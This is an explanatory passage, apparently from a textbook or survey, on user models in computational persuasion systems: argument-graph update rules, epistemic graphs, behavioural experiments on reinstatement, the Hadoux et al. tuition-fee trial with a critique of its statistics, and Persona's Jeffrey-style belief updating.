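expected utility = *P*(A) × 1 + (1 − *P*(A)) × (−1) = 2*P*(A) − 1.

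For the listener who is certain of B and undecided about A, this gives:

| What the system says | Expected utility if the listener is trusting | Expected utility if the listener is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| C, then A | 1 | 1 |

A system that uses the trusting rule says "Take the train" and stops, because it expects a utility of 1, the maximum, and adding C can't improve on that. If the listener in fact follows the strict rule, the system achieves 0, the same as if it had said nothing. This listener needed to hear C first. Nothing attacks C, so they would have accepted it and dropped B, leaving no objection to A.

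The user model matched all of the listener's initial beliefs, but the system failed because it incorrectly predicted how the listener would react. It also cannot detect this error, since its user model now puts the listener's belief in A at 1.

Such a user model changes with each move, but only in response to the system's own statements. As long as the listener contributes nothing, the designers could work out every update before the conversation begins. In that sense, the model is as fixed as the user models in model reconciliation.

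The system can get real evidence of the listener's beliefs by asking. *Domain Modelling in Computational Persuasion for Behaviour Change in Healthcare* (Chalaguine, Hadoux and colleagues, 2018) shows an interface that displays one of the system's arguments with a counterargument below it, and the user picks from a menu how strongly they believe the counterargument. On other screens, the user answers questions about facts and about their goals. The travel assistant could show B and ask the listener how far they agree. If they agree, it gives C before A, and if they don't, it goes straight to A. To plan before the listener has answered, it calculates the best continuation for each possible answer and weights each result by that answer's probability under the user model.

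When a system stores a single number for each argument, a value of 0.5 for B could mean either that the listener is undecided about delays or that the system has no idea what the listener thinks. Asking the listener a question is much more useful in the second case, but the number doesn't show which case applies. *Comfort or safety?* lists uncertainty about the listener's beliefs among the problems that later papers took up, along with gathering the starting values from crowds of other people. Persona, the explanation system by Tang and colleagues, revises its probabilities by a different formula.

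### Epistemic graphs

The four rules assume that every listener reads the argument graph in the same way and that arguments only attack one another. *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* (Hunter, Polberg and Thimm, 2019) removes both assumptions. An epistemic graph has arrows for attack, for support, and for influences that are neither. It also has constraints, which are formulas that specify how belief in some arguments limits belief in others.

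In their example, which also involves a late train, Jack and Jill are on their way to work and wonder whether they will arrive on time. Both have heard that this train usually runs a little late, but both have an app that predicts an on-time arrival.

Jack takes the train often and has learned not to rely on the app. He believes that the app predicts a punctual arrival, but this has no effect on whether he expects one. Jill is new to the line, and the app has always been right for her. She will expect to be on time as long as she believes the app more than the passenger who told her about the delays. As a constraint, with *P*(app) for her belief in the argument from the app:

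*P*(app) > *P*(passenger) → *P*(on time) > 0.5.

The same graph therefore needs different constraints for different people, partly because people leave things unsaid in everyday arguments. Someone who says "The app shows us on time" may mean that we will be on time, or only that the app predicts it.

Constraints can also be looser than the rationality condition. For a traveller who doesn't mind a short delay, a designer could write *P*(B) > 0.5 → *P*(A) ≤ 0.7, so that the objection weakens the recommendation without defeating it. The right constraints can also depend on the subject. Hunter and his co-authors describe an earlier experiment in which people judged two stories differently even though they had the same formal structure. One was about competing weather forecasts and the other about a mechanic's opinion of a used car, and people apparently drew on what they knew about forecasts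 and mechanics.

Under constraints, a change to one argument can affect others, so updating takes more than moving probability in or out of a set. In *Updating Belief in Arguments in Epistemic Graphs*, Hunter, Polberg and Potyka look for the probability distribution that satisfies the new constraints while changing the old beliefs as little as possible. They apply epistemic graphs to persuasion in *Delegated Updates in Epistemic Graphs for Opponent Modelling*, where the system has to update its user model at every move.

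This flexibility requires the system to have information about each listener's constraints as well as their beliefs, and it still depends on having the relevant arguments in the graph. The 2019 paper gives the example of Rachel, whom a program is trying to persuade to stop smoking. She selects two objections from its list. It answers one to her satisfaction. In reply to the other, it suggests yoga classes, because earlier users had responded well to them. Rachel uses a wheelchair and the classes don't suit her, so she strongly disagrees and ends the conversation before the program can offer its alternative. No update rule could have prevented this, because the program had no information about the wheelchair.

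### How people respond to attack and defence

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested the pattern of the train graph on people. They approached 20 participants in offices, shopping malls and other places in Dubai and gave them short arguments such as these:

- Mary does not limit her phone usage, so she has a large phone bill.
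- Mary has a speech disorder, so she limits her phone usage.
- Mary is a singer, so she does not have a speech disorder.

Participants rated the conclusion of the initial argument on a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). They did this for six sets of arguments, each time seeing the initial argument alone, then with its attacker, then with the attacker and the defender.

| What participants saw | Average confidence in the initial conclusion |
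|---|---|
| The argument alone | 5.9 |
| The argument and its attacker | 4.0 |
| The argument, its attacker and the defender | 5.2 |

Attacking an argument lowered participants' confidence in it, and defending it raised their confidence again, as Dung's theory predicts. But participants remained less confident in a defended argument than in one that nobody had attacked, whereas in the theory the two are equally acceptable.

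A separate group of 18 people rated the attacker's conclusion. Their average confidence in it was 5.1 without the defender and 4.1 with it, which is about the middle of the scale. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, belief in the attacker fell from 0.68 to 0.52, which corresponds to *k* ≈ 0.24 in Hunter's refinement function. The attacker lowered belief in the initial argument from 0.82 to 0.5, which corresponds to *k* ≈ 0.39. The conversion is rough, since people rated conclusions and not whole arguments, and averages hide differences between individuals. Even so, both values are far below the *k* = 1 that the trusting and strict rules use when they let a listener drop an argument completely. On this evidence, partial updates like those of the ambivalent rule are more realistic.

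Confidence also recovered only partly in a larger sample. In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the experiment online with 130 people, 103 of whom finished it. Average confidence in the argument was 5.61 when it appeared alone and 5.21 after it was attacked and then defended.

The cause of this effect is less clear. Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that people set their own doubts aside for the sake of an experiment until the experimenter raises an objection, which prompts them to think of others. If that were right, showing all three arguments at once should have reduced the effect. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues tried this with another 130 people, and the average was no higher, at 5.12. The researchers suggest that some participants may have seen the attacks as mutual, since "Mary is a singer, so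 she does not have a speech disorder" and "Mary has a speech disorder" contradict each other. If the attacker and the defender attack each other, the theory no longer guarantees that the initial argument stands.

They also warn against using such results to decide how people should reason, since people are bad at probability and no one considers that a flaw in probability theory. This objection is weaker for a user model, which is supposed to describe how the listener reasons, including any mistakes.

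### When listeners bring their own opinions

Polberg and Hunter chose a topic on which people have opinions, the flu vaccine, rather than one like Mary's phone bill, on which most have none. They wrote two dialogues of five steps each and recruited 69 people online. Eleven of them judged both dialogues, which gave 40 responses per dialogue. At each step, participants rated their agreement with every statement so far on a seven-level scale and said how the statements were related.

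The results support parts of Hunter's user model. Most participants used four or more levels of agreement, so the labels accepted, rejected and undecided would not have been enough to describe their views. Participants also largely respected the rationality condition. Polberg and Hunter describe their result as close to the 78% that Rosenfeld and Kraus found for the equivalent requirement in an earlier study. Some exceptions were quite sensible. In the first dialogue, one speaker says that hospital staff don't need flu shots, and the other replies that the shots would be good for staff because they are exposed to the virus a lot. Several participants agreed with both, reasoning that the shots would benefit staff but nobody should force staff to have them.

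Participants were less likely to follow the more demanding conditions, such as believing an argument when they disbelieve everything that attacks it. Polberg and Hunter attribute this partly to objections that participants had but did not mention. They suggest that if a listener avoids contradictions but rejects arguments for no visible reason, the system is probably missing some of the listener's arguments and should ask for them.

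The update rules do worse. In the first dialogue, the speaker who opposes the shots argues at the second step that a mask is enough protection. This attacks the argument that exposed staff would benefit from a shot. Under the trusting rule, the listener should immediately drop the argument about staff. But 90% of participants agreed with it at all five steps, and the other 10% disagreed with it throughout. The strict rule can explain this only if those who agreed already believed an objection to the mask argument. That is possible, because the next statement in the dialogue raises one, that flu also spreads by touch. However, the participants were watching two fictional people argue, and people might respond differently when a system addresses them directly.

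The second dialogue, about whether the children's vaccine is safe, changed a few more minds. On that claim, 17.5% of participants switched at least once between agreeing, disagreeing and being undecided. Most of the notable changes followed false statements about mercury in the vaccine. The correction, that the manufacturers had removed the mercury compound over 15 years earlier, sometimes made things worse, because a few participants took it as an admission that the compound had been dangerous.

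That reaction points to a problem with all four rules, which calculate an argument's effect from the attacks in the system's graph, although the listener may see different ones. In the first dialogue, no more than half of the participants recognised all the intended attacks at any step, and only 30% did at the last step. Participants recognised individual attacks more often, with 53% to 69% of responses identifying them as reasons against their target.

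Suppose the strict listener in the train example has a 60% chance of seeing that C counts against B. Those who don't see it accept that the line was rebuilt but still believe that it is often late, so A still fails. The expected utility of "C, then A" drops from 1 to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Polberg and Hunter propose handling this uncertainty with a second probability distribution, over argument graphs. The system would treat the share of people who draw a particular graph as the chance that the next listener sees the dialogue that way.

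### Whether to raise an objection at all

"C, then A" persuades both trusting and strict listeners, but the incomplete recovery that Rahwan and colleagues found makes it riskier than it first appeared. If the listener has never thought about delays, telling them that the line was rebuilt may bring the subject up. Rahwan and colleagues therefore advise persuasive systems to avoid topics that could reveal an objection, even if they have a good reply, and to keep the reply ready in case the listener raises the objection.

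Their averages give a rough estimate of when C is worth mentioning. Suppose that mentioning C has the same effect as showing people the attacker and the defender together, which puts confidence in A at 5.2. If the system says only A, confidence is 5.9 for a listener who has no objection and 4.0 for one who already believes B. With *q* as the probability that the listener believes B, the average without C is 5.9 − 1.9*q*. This falls below 5.2 when *q* is greater than about 0.37, so the system should mention C only if it thinks the probability that the listener believes B is above that level.

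The decision depends entirely on the estimate of *q*. Asking the listener could improve that estimate, but the question "Do you think that line is often late?" may itself suggest the objection. The calculation also considers only confidence, so if the rebuilt line was part of the system's reason for choosing the train, the system would still have to mention C to explain that choice.

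## Filling in the user model from data about other people

The travel assistant's designers could ask other people beforehand and use their answers to guess what a new user believes. This would avoid asking the user about delays, which might suggest the objection to them.

Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, built a full system of this kind and tested it in a trial about the £9,000 a year that most UK universities charged for tuition. The system asks which side a person is on and then argues for the other. The researchers wrote 146 arguments based on online forums and newspaper articles and arranged them in two overlapping argument graphs, one with 119 arguments for persuading people to keep the fees and one with 106 for persuading people to abolish them.

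### From ratings to a mixture of beliefs

The researchers divided the arguments into 13 groups and had 80 people rate each group. They never put an argument in the same group as a direct attack on it, because they wanted people to judge each argument separately. Raters used a slider from −5 to 5 and considered both whether the statements were true and whether the reasoning held.

An average of the 80 ratings would hide a lot. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, an average of 0.5 could come from 80 undecided people, or from 40 who fully agree and 40 who fully disagree. The system therefore stores a beta distribution for each argument, a curve that gives the relative probability of every possible belief *x* between 0 and 1:

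*f*(*x*) is proportional to *x*^(α−1) × (1 − *x*)^(β−1).

The two parameters of the beta distribution, α and β, set its shape, and its mean is α / (α + β). When they are equal, the mean is always 0.5, but the spread depends on their size. With both at 50, almost everyone is close to 0.5. With both at 1, every degree of belief is equally likely, so the system has no information about what the listener thinks. With both at 0.1, most people are near 0 or near 1.

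A single beta curve cannot have both a hump in the middle and peaks at the ends. For populations with several camps, the system adds up several curves and gives each a weight. Hadoux and colleagues show the result for the argument that university education is an investment in the whole country's economy, so everyone should contribute to it:

| Weight | α | β | Mean belief | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
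| 0.85 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 0.50 | A broad hump around the middle |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.21 | Peaks at both ends, with more people near 0 |

The fitting algorithm chooses the number of curves by weighing how well they match the ratings against how complicated the mixture becomes.

A system could use existing data, such as a medical record, to work out which group a new user belongs to. The tuition-fee system instead took its estimates of belief in every argument except the goal from the crowd, according to *Strategic argumentation dialogues for persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2023), the journal version of the paper. It personalised only the listener's concerns. Modelling separate groups would have made people wait longer for each reply.

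### Predicting concerns from personality

To take account of a listener's concerns, the system needs data on which concerns each argument affects. For each group of arguments, at least 40 people chose up to three concerns per argument from a list that included student finances, education, fairness and the economy. The researchers kept a concern if it received more than half as many votes as the most popular one for that argument.

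Another 110 people ranked the concerns by importance. On average, education came first, student well-being second and government finances last. They also took a ten-item personality test and gave their age, sex, student status and number of children. The researchers used this data to train a decision tree for each pair of concerns. Each tree sorts people into groups through a series of questions about their traits, then gives the share of each group that ranked one concern above the other. For example, the tree for the economy and fairness groups people by conscientiousness and neuroticism.

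A newcomer fills in the same questionnaire, and the system looks up which concerns they are likely to put first. This resembles the stereotypes in Grundy, the novel recommender from 1979, except that here the stereotypes come from data. But there isn't much data, since each tree divides 110 people into smaller groups. Hadoux and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether participants' choices of argument followed the predicted preferences. They relied on earlier checks on two other topics, cycling to work and doing more sport. The predictions stay fixed throughout the dialogue.

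### Choosing an argument by simulating the listener

The system opens with the claim it wants the listener to accept, and the listener selects one or more objections from a menu. For the claim that universities should keep charging the fee, the menu includes the objections that fees are unfair and that they leave students in debt. Listeners who find no suitable objection can instead choose an option saying that they agree with the claim or that they disagree. The system replies, the listener gets a menu of objections to the replies, and so on. The system must answer every objection in the first round but may leave some unanswered later.

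There are too many possible dialogues to evaluate them all, so the system samples them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in the Go program AlphaGo. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Starting from the current point in the dialogue, follow moves that have scored well so far, but sometimes try moves that earlier simulations have rarely explored.
2. On reaching a point with no recorded continuations, add the possible next moves to the tree.
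3. Play out the rest of the dialogue with a simulated listener.
4. Score the finished dialogue and use the score to update the value of the moves that led to it.

After 1,000 simulations, the system makes the move with the highest value. Participants waited between half a second and five seconds for a reply.

The program uses the user model to simulate a listener. For each possible objection, it draws a belief from the mixture and counts the objection as believed if the value is above 0.5. With the mixture in the table, slightly under half of the draws are above 0.5. The program ranks the believed objections by strength of belief and by the listener's predicted concerns. The simulated listener then raises a random number of them from the top of the list, possibly none, because real people may keep objections to themselves.

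The score of a dialogue is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how well the system's arguments match the listener's concerns, and the other is the predicted final belief in the goal.

To calculate the concern score, the program compares the concerns behind each reply with those behind the other possible replies. Suppose the travel assistant can answer "that line is often late" by saying that the line was rebuilt, which addresses punctuality, or that passengers get a refund for delays, which addresses money. If 70% of similar people rank punctuality above money, the first answer scores 0.7 and the second 0.3.

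The belief calculation replaces Hunter's update rules with a formula in which each attack can reduce belief by degrees. Suppose that, in the train graph, the program draws initial beliefs of 0.8 for A (take the train), 0.6 for B (the line is often late) and 0.7 for C (the line was rebuilt).

- B lowers belief in A to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32.
- C lowers belief in B to 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18.
- Since B is now at or below 0.5, A recovers part of the distance to 1: 0.32 + (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.88.

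This result is higher than A's starting value of 0.8. Hadoux and colleagues wanted a lower value, because Rahwan and colleagues had found that defended arguments recover only partly. In their worked example, the same three values give 0.71, but only because B also recovers, which their definition rules out while people still believe C. They also note that nobody has tested such formulas against people's actual beliefs.

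### What the trial found

The trial compared this tailored system with one that used the same graphs and dialogue protocol but chose its counterarguments at random. Participants marked their opinion before and after the dialogue on a slider that ran from −3 (against abolishing the fees) to 3 (for abolishing them) and excluded 0.

| | Tailored system | Random system |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 126 | 119 |
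| Average change towards the system's side | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Moved towards the system's side | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Did not move | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Moved away from it | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| Average change in complete dialogues | 0.165 | 0.203 |

The two averages differ by 0.023 on a scale six points wide. The tailored system moved slightly more people in each direction. In complete dialogues, where the system answered every objection and the listener never reported an unlisted one, the random system moved people more. This comparison is weaker evidence because both the listener and the system affected whether a dialogue was complete.

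Hadoux and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the tailored system is better at changing beliefs. They tested each system separately and found a statistically significant change for the tailored system (*p* = 0.018) but not for the random one (*p* = 0.84). To show that the systems differ, they would have to test the difference between the two groups' changes.

The *p*-values are also oddly far apart given how close the averages are, probably because the test used raw slider positions. People persuaded to keep the fees move down the slider and people persuaded to abolish them move up, so the two movements cancel out. The figures for the random system fit this explanation. It moved both groups towards the side it argued for, by an average of 0.094 when it argued for keeping the fees and 0.309 when it argued for abolishing them. Adding the second group would normally lower the *p*-value, but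 it was 0.16 for the "keep" group alone and 0.84 for everyone together.

Among people who heard the case for keeping the fees, nothing cancels out, and the results favour tailoring. The tailored system moved them by 0.146 on average (*p* = 0.004), compared with 0.094 for the random one. But among the 51 people who heard the case for abolishing the fees, the random system moved them more, by 0.309 compared with 0.224 for the tailored one.

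The appendix of the journal version compares the two systems more directly. It finds no significant difference in people's final opinions, with *p* = 0.99 for all participants, 0.77 for those who heard the case for keeping the fees and 0.57 for complete dialogues. These tests could easily miss a small effect, because they compare final opinions rather than how much each person's opinion changed. Neither version of the paper reports a test of whether that change differed between the systems. The 2021 abstract calls the tailored system "superior" to the random one, while the 2023 abstract states only that the study compares them. The discussion in the 2023 version still describes the tailored choices as outperforming the baseline.

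Some percentages in the text are also too favourable. Hadoux and colleagues write that 55.77% of the people who used the tailored system changed their minds in the intended direction, but this figure covers only complete dialogues. They also write that the tailored system produced a little under 5 percentage points more positive changes than the random system, and just over 1 point more negative ones. In their tables, the differences are about 3 points for positive changes and 4 points for negative ones.

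Even a clear win would not have shown that the user model was responsible, because the tailored system also planned ahead, which the random one did not, and left objections unanswered in only 2% of dialogues, compared with 19% for the random system. A fairer test of personalisation would give both systems the same search but have one use the population's average preferences. Hadoux and colleagues call for trials of systems that use only beliefs or only concerns. They cite an earlier study with 100 participants in which choosing arguments by concern was more persuasive than choosing at random, so the idea has some support from outside this trial.

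The trial gives clearer evidence about acceptability semantics. In a complete dialogue, the system has answered every objection, so its claim is accepted under Dung's semantics. But more than a third of participants in these dialogues moved away from the claim, whichever system they talked to.

### What a fixed menu hides

In 15% of dialogues with the tailored system and 18% with the random one, the listener at some point chose the option for disagreeing for a reason not listed. The 146 arguments did not cover these people's objections, even though Hadoux and colleagues had studied the topic in newspapers and forums. They conclude that their graphs needed more arguments.

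The true share may be higher, because people can also pick a listed objection that only roughly matches their own. The system then answers the listed objection and records the dialogue as complete. When people report that nothing fits, their report shows that they have an objection but not what it is. If they have selected no other objection in that round, the dialogue ends. A traveller who dislikes the train because they get travel-sick would therefore receive no reply, even though they had told the system that they disagreed.

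A menu may also prompt objections by listing reasons the listener had never considered. Both systems in the trial used menus, so comparing them cannot measure this effect.

With menus, the system doesn't have to interpret free text. Hadoux and colleagues describe another chatbot about tuition fees that lets people type their objections, then looks for the closest match among more than 1,000 crowdsourced arguments. This covers more objections, but the closest match can still be wrong. Large language models can write a new argument for each listener.

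### Predicting which argument a person will use

A system could also learn from what people say in discussions. In *Providing Arguments in Discussions on the Basis of the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2016) tested several ways of predicting a person's next argument, using experiments with more than 1,000 participants.

In one experiment, 142 people read six short conversations and chose what to say next from four options. In one, a couple is discussing whether to buy an SUV. One partner has just objected that it is too expensive, and participants replied as the other, who wants the car. The most popular reply, chosen by 37%, was that banks offer good car loans. According to Dung's semantics, this is the only one of the four arguments that fails, because another option, that interest rates on car loans will be high, attacks it. "SUVs are very safe" has no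 attacker, but it doesn't address the price. Most people chose an argument directly related to the last thing said.

Over all six conversations, predicting an argument that the semantics accept would be right 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing at random and 43% for predicting the most popular choice. In this experiment, data about other people therefore predicted choices better than a theory of which arguments are acceptable.

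People also departed from the theory in longer discussions. Rosenfeld and Kraus analysed 64 recorded phone conversations about capital punishment and jury trials, as well as online chats in which 144 students discussed flu vaccination. In these discussions, 22% of speakers used at least two arguments that contradicted each other, so a user model that only allows consistent sets of arguments could not represent them.

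Machine learning gave the most accurate predictions. The program used earlier discussions of the same topic, along with features of the speaker and the conversation so far. When allowed three guesses, it predicted the next argument with up to 76% accuracy. In the phone conversations and chats, a simple rule that picked arguments close to the current point in the graph reached 57%, also with three guesses.

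Rosenfeld and Kraus used the predictions to build assistants that suggest arguments to someone who is talking to another person. The best of nine assistants combined machine learning with the rule about closeness. Participants were more satisfied with it and used its suggestions more often. A system that persuades or explains has a different task, and would use the predictions to prepare for objections. It would also need records of earlier discussions on the same topic. In these experiments, a human annotator first had to turn the phone conversations into arguments.

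The predictions are about what people say, which may differ from what they believe. The partner who brings up car loans may also believe that SUVs are safe but consider that irrelevant to the price. An objection that people tend to keep to themselves would rarely appear in the training data, even if many of them believe it.

### Inferring unspoken beliefs from earlier dialogues

Once a listener has raised one argument, a system can use earlier dialogues to estimate which other arguments they know. *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues* (Hadjinikolis, Siantos and colleagues, 2013) proposed this for software agents that argue with one another. *Building Support-based Opponent Models in Persuasion Dialogues* (Hadjinikolis, Modgil and Black, 2015) explains and extends the method.

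The agent keeps a graph of the arguments that its opponents have used. An arrow from one argument to another has a weight between 0 and 1, which records how often opponents who used the first went on to defend it with the second. Suppose 100 travellers tell the assistant that the line is often late. It tells each of them that the line was rebuilt, and 30 reply that the new signals keep failing. The arrow from "often late" to "signals keep failing" then has a weight of 0.3.

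When a new traveller mentions delays, the assistant fills in its user model in three steps:

1. It lists every argument that the traveller could build from what the user model already contains.
2. It finds the arguments that these point to in the graph, here the one about signals.
3. It adds the premises of those arguments to the user model, with a confidence based on the weights.

The assistant can now prepare an answer about the signals before anyone mentions them. Because it adds premises rather than whole arguments, it can also combine these premises with other assumed beliefs to anticipate an objection that no earlier traveller raised.

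The computation needed to calculate these confidences exactly grows exponentially with the amount of related information, so the 2013 paper estimates them by random sampling. The 2015 paper adds further kinds of connection between arguments. Two arguments may be related because they attack the same target, as "the line is often late" and "the ticket is too expensive" both count against taking the train. They may also be related by content, for instance if they share a conclusion or if the claim of one is a premise of the other. Hadjinikolis and colleagues argue that when two arguments are connected by content, someone who knows one is more likely to know the other.

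The agent's past behaviour limits what it can learn. If the assistant had never told anyone that the line was rebuilt, nobody would have replied that the signals keep failing, and the graph would have no arrow between the two arguments. The weight of 0.3 also describes the previous 100 travellers as a group. The new traveller either knows about the signals or doesn't, but until they say more, the assistant can only use the group's figure.

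## Learning an individual's user model during the dialogue

Persona, the system by Tang and colleagues, builds its user model from one person's answers during the conversation. After each argument, it adjusts the model to match that person's confidence in the argument.

The user model is a probability distribution over possible worlds. Each world makes every basic statement either true or false, so three statements give eight worlds. At the start, Persona gives every world the same probability. As in Hunter's user model, belief in a statement is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true, and belief in an argument is the total probability of the worlds in which all its premises are true.

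Suppose the travel assistant works with three statements: the train will get you there on time, you should take the train, and the station is near the meeting. It opens with argument A, "The train will get you there on time, so you should take it." A holds in two of the eight worlds, so belief in A starts at 0.25, while belief in each separate statement starts at 0.5. An argument that needed all three statements to be true would start at 0.125. The uniform start therefore gives lower initial belief to arguments that need more statements to be true. A rating overrides the starting value of any argument that comes up, but objections the listener doesn't voice never get a rating.

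### From a rating to a probability

Persona assumes that a person's rating of an argument can differ from their actual belief in it. Tang and colleagues draw on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's psychological theory of decisions under uncertainty, which holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Someone who rates an argument at 0.6 may therefore hold a belief closer to 0.67.

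Write *x* for the probability and *c* for the confidence that the listener reports. Persona assumes that

*c* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(2*x* − 1)^*r* if *x* > 0.5,

*c* = *s* − *s*(1 − 2*x*)^*r* if *x* ≤ 0.5.

Both parameters can differ from person to person. *s* is the rating someone gives when *x* is 0.5, and it lies between 0 and 1. *r* is at least 1 and sets how strongly the curve bends. With *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, the rating equals the probability.

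Since Persona observes *c* and needs *x*, it uses the inverse:

*x* = ½ + ½((*c* − *s*)/(1 − *s*))^(1/*r*) if *c* > *s*,

*x* = ½ − ½((*s* − *c*)/*s*)^(1/*r*) if *c* ≤ *s*.

The parameters can make a large difference. These are the probabilities that the formula gives for five possible ratings:

| Rating | *s* = 0.5, *r* = 1 | *s* = 0.5, *r* = 3 | *s* = 0.3, *r* = 3 | *s* = 0.7, *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
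| Very low (0.1) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Low (0.3) | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Average (0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| High (0.7) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Very high (0.9) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Persona infers from an answer of "average" that a cautious rater (*s* = 0.3) believes the argument but a generous rater (*s* = 0.7) doesn't.

The function is only loosely linked to prospect theory. The theory compares people's perception of a probability with its actual value, as in a lottery with known odds. An argument about a train has no known odds, and Tang and colleagues define *x* itself as how likely the listener thinks the argument is to be true. Some settings also contradict the theory. With *s* = 0.3 and *r* = 1, people would understate every probability, including the small ones that the theory says they overstate. The function is easier to defend as a correction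 for the way each person uses a rating scale.

### Updating the possible worlds

Once Persona has a probability *x* for an argument A, it rescales the worlds so that those in which A holds add up to *x* and the others add up to 1 − *x*:

*P*′(*m*) = *x* · *P*(*m*) / *P*(A) if A holds in world *m*,

*P*′(*m*) = (1 − *x*) · *P*(*m*) / (1 − *P*(A)) if it does not.

Tang and colleagues work through an example with three unnamed statements, which fits the travel assistant's three statements. The listener rates A at 0.6. With *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 1.5, this gives *x* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1/0.5)^(1/1.5) ≈ 0.67. The two worlds in which A holds share this 0.67 equally, so each rises from 0.125 to 0.335. The other six share the remaining 0.33 and fall to 0.055 each.

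The listener then replies, "The station isn't near the meeting, so I shouldn't take the train," with a probability of 0.9. This argument holds in two of the six worlds that have just become less likely. They now rise to 0.45 each, and the ranking reverses:

| Possible worlds | Start | After A | After the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, take the train (2 worlds) | 0.125 each | 0.335 each | 0.038 each |
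| Station not near, don't take the train (2 worlds) | 0.125 each | 0.055 each | 0.45 each |
| The other 4 worlds | 0.125 each | 0.055 each | 0.006 each |

Belief that the listener should take the train rises from 0.5 to 0.78, then falls to 0.09. The listener never withdrew their rating of A, but A and the reply cannot both hold in the same world, so a probability of 0.9 for the reply leaves at most 0.1 for A.

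Hunter's update rules assume how far an argument moves the listener. Persona uses the listener's own rating instead, so it can detect when an argument has failed. But as Tang and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper, a low rating doesn't show which part of the argument the listener doubts. Suppose a listener's rating of A converts to 0.2. The listener's modelled belief that the train will be on time then falls from 0.5 to 0.47, and so does their belief that they should take it. One listener might expect a delay, while another expects a punctual train but sees no reason to take it. The user model is identical for both, even though telling them that the line was rebuilt would help only the one who expects a delay.

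### Why the latest rating replaces the old belief

Tang and colleagues call their update Bayesian. In the standard Bayesian rule, a person who learns something becomes certain of it. Persona's update has the form of a more flexible rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates with a gambler looking at a cloudy sky. The gambler becomes more confident, though not certain, that the racecourse will be muddy. This also makes them more confident in a horse that runs well on mud. For any statement *H*, Jeffrey's rule gives

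*P*′(*H*) = *x* · *P*(*H* | A) + (1 − *x*) · *P*(*H* | not A),

where *P*(*H* | A) is the old probability of *H* within the worlds where A holds.

If *H* is A, the formula reduces to *P*′(A) = *x*, so the new belief in A does not depend on the old one. A rating that converts to 0.67 sets the user model's belief in A to 0.67, whether it was previously 0.05 or 0.95.

The main alternative, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, combines new evidence with the old belief. If the rating counted as evidence of two to one in favour of A, an old belief of 0.05 would rise to about 0.10 and one of 0.95 to about 0.97. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) describes Jeffrey's rule as correction and Pearl's as improvement. In its example, a disease affects 1% of people, and a test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone reading the result in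 poor light is 80% sure that it is positive. The probability of disease is then 12% by Jeffrey's rule and 3% by Pearl's.

Correction is a reasonable choice for Persona. The rating is the listener's own report of what they now believe, so it should count for more than the system's earlier guess. But a careless click counts as much as a considered answer, and Persona cannot average out such errors by asking again because its dialogues do not allow repeated arguments.

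Jeffrey's rule also makes the order of the conversation matter. If the listener had mentioned the station first and rated A afterwards, the same two probabilities would have put belief in taking the train at 0.68 instead of 0.09. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) shows that the order makes no difference with Pearl's method. Jacobs suggests that sensitivity to order may suit a model of human thinking, because people read "Bob visits Alice" differently before and after learning that Alice is pregnant. A later rating should take priority if the listener has changed their mind. But someone who knew all along that the station was far away may not have considered it when rating A, and Persona would treat their reply as a change of mind too.

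A separate problem is that the uniform start makes all basic statements independent of one another, and the update connects them only through arguments that come up. If a listener mentions delays, Persona's probability that they also know the signals keep failing stays at 0.5 until an argument involves that statement. The method by Hadjinikolis and colleagues would have used earlier dialogues to connect the two. Persona could in principle start from probabilities based on such data, since Jeffrey's rule works with any starting distribution.

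Even with a better start, Jeffrey's rule is too rigid for some changes of mind. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg gives the example of a jelly bean that looks red. Whether the lighting is tricky has no bearing on the bean's colour until someone has relied on how the bean looks. After that, learning that the lighting is tricky should make them less sure that the bean is red. Jeffrey's rule can't produce this drop, because it keeps the lighting and the bean's colour independent. Likewise, a listener might accept that the line was rebuilt and later find out that the assistant's information is unreliable. Unless an argument links the rebuilding to the assistant's reliability, the user model keeps the old belief that the line was rebuilt. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also raises the practical objection that the rule requires a complete account of what an observation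 changed directly. A single rating may not capture every effect an argument had on the listener.

Experiments on belief revision suggest that arguments often have wider effects. After the two experiments on worry and concentration, *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports a third that replaced general rules with several specific cases. The 60 participants made 2.14 changes on average in the simplest problems, where one was enough to remove the inconsistency, and 3.81 in the hardest, where two were enough. Persona would register the extra changes only if a later argument involved the same statements.

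### The Blitzcrank study

Tang and colleagues tested Persona on conversations about Luminara Gardens, a fictional venue for a company team-building event. They recruited 200 people online and kept the data from 184 after checking for attention and coherence. Each participant talked to an assistant called Blitzcrank for up to five rounds. A round had four steps:

1. Blitzcrank gave an argument about whether the venue was suitable.
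2. The participant rated their confidence in it on the five-point scale from "very low" to "very high".
3. They chose a counterargument from three options, each with its own level of confidence.
4. They ranked four preset perspectives on the venue. Each perspective corresponded to a possible world.

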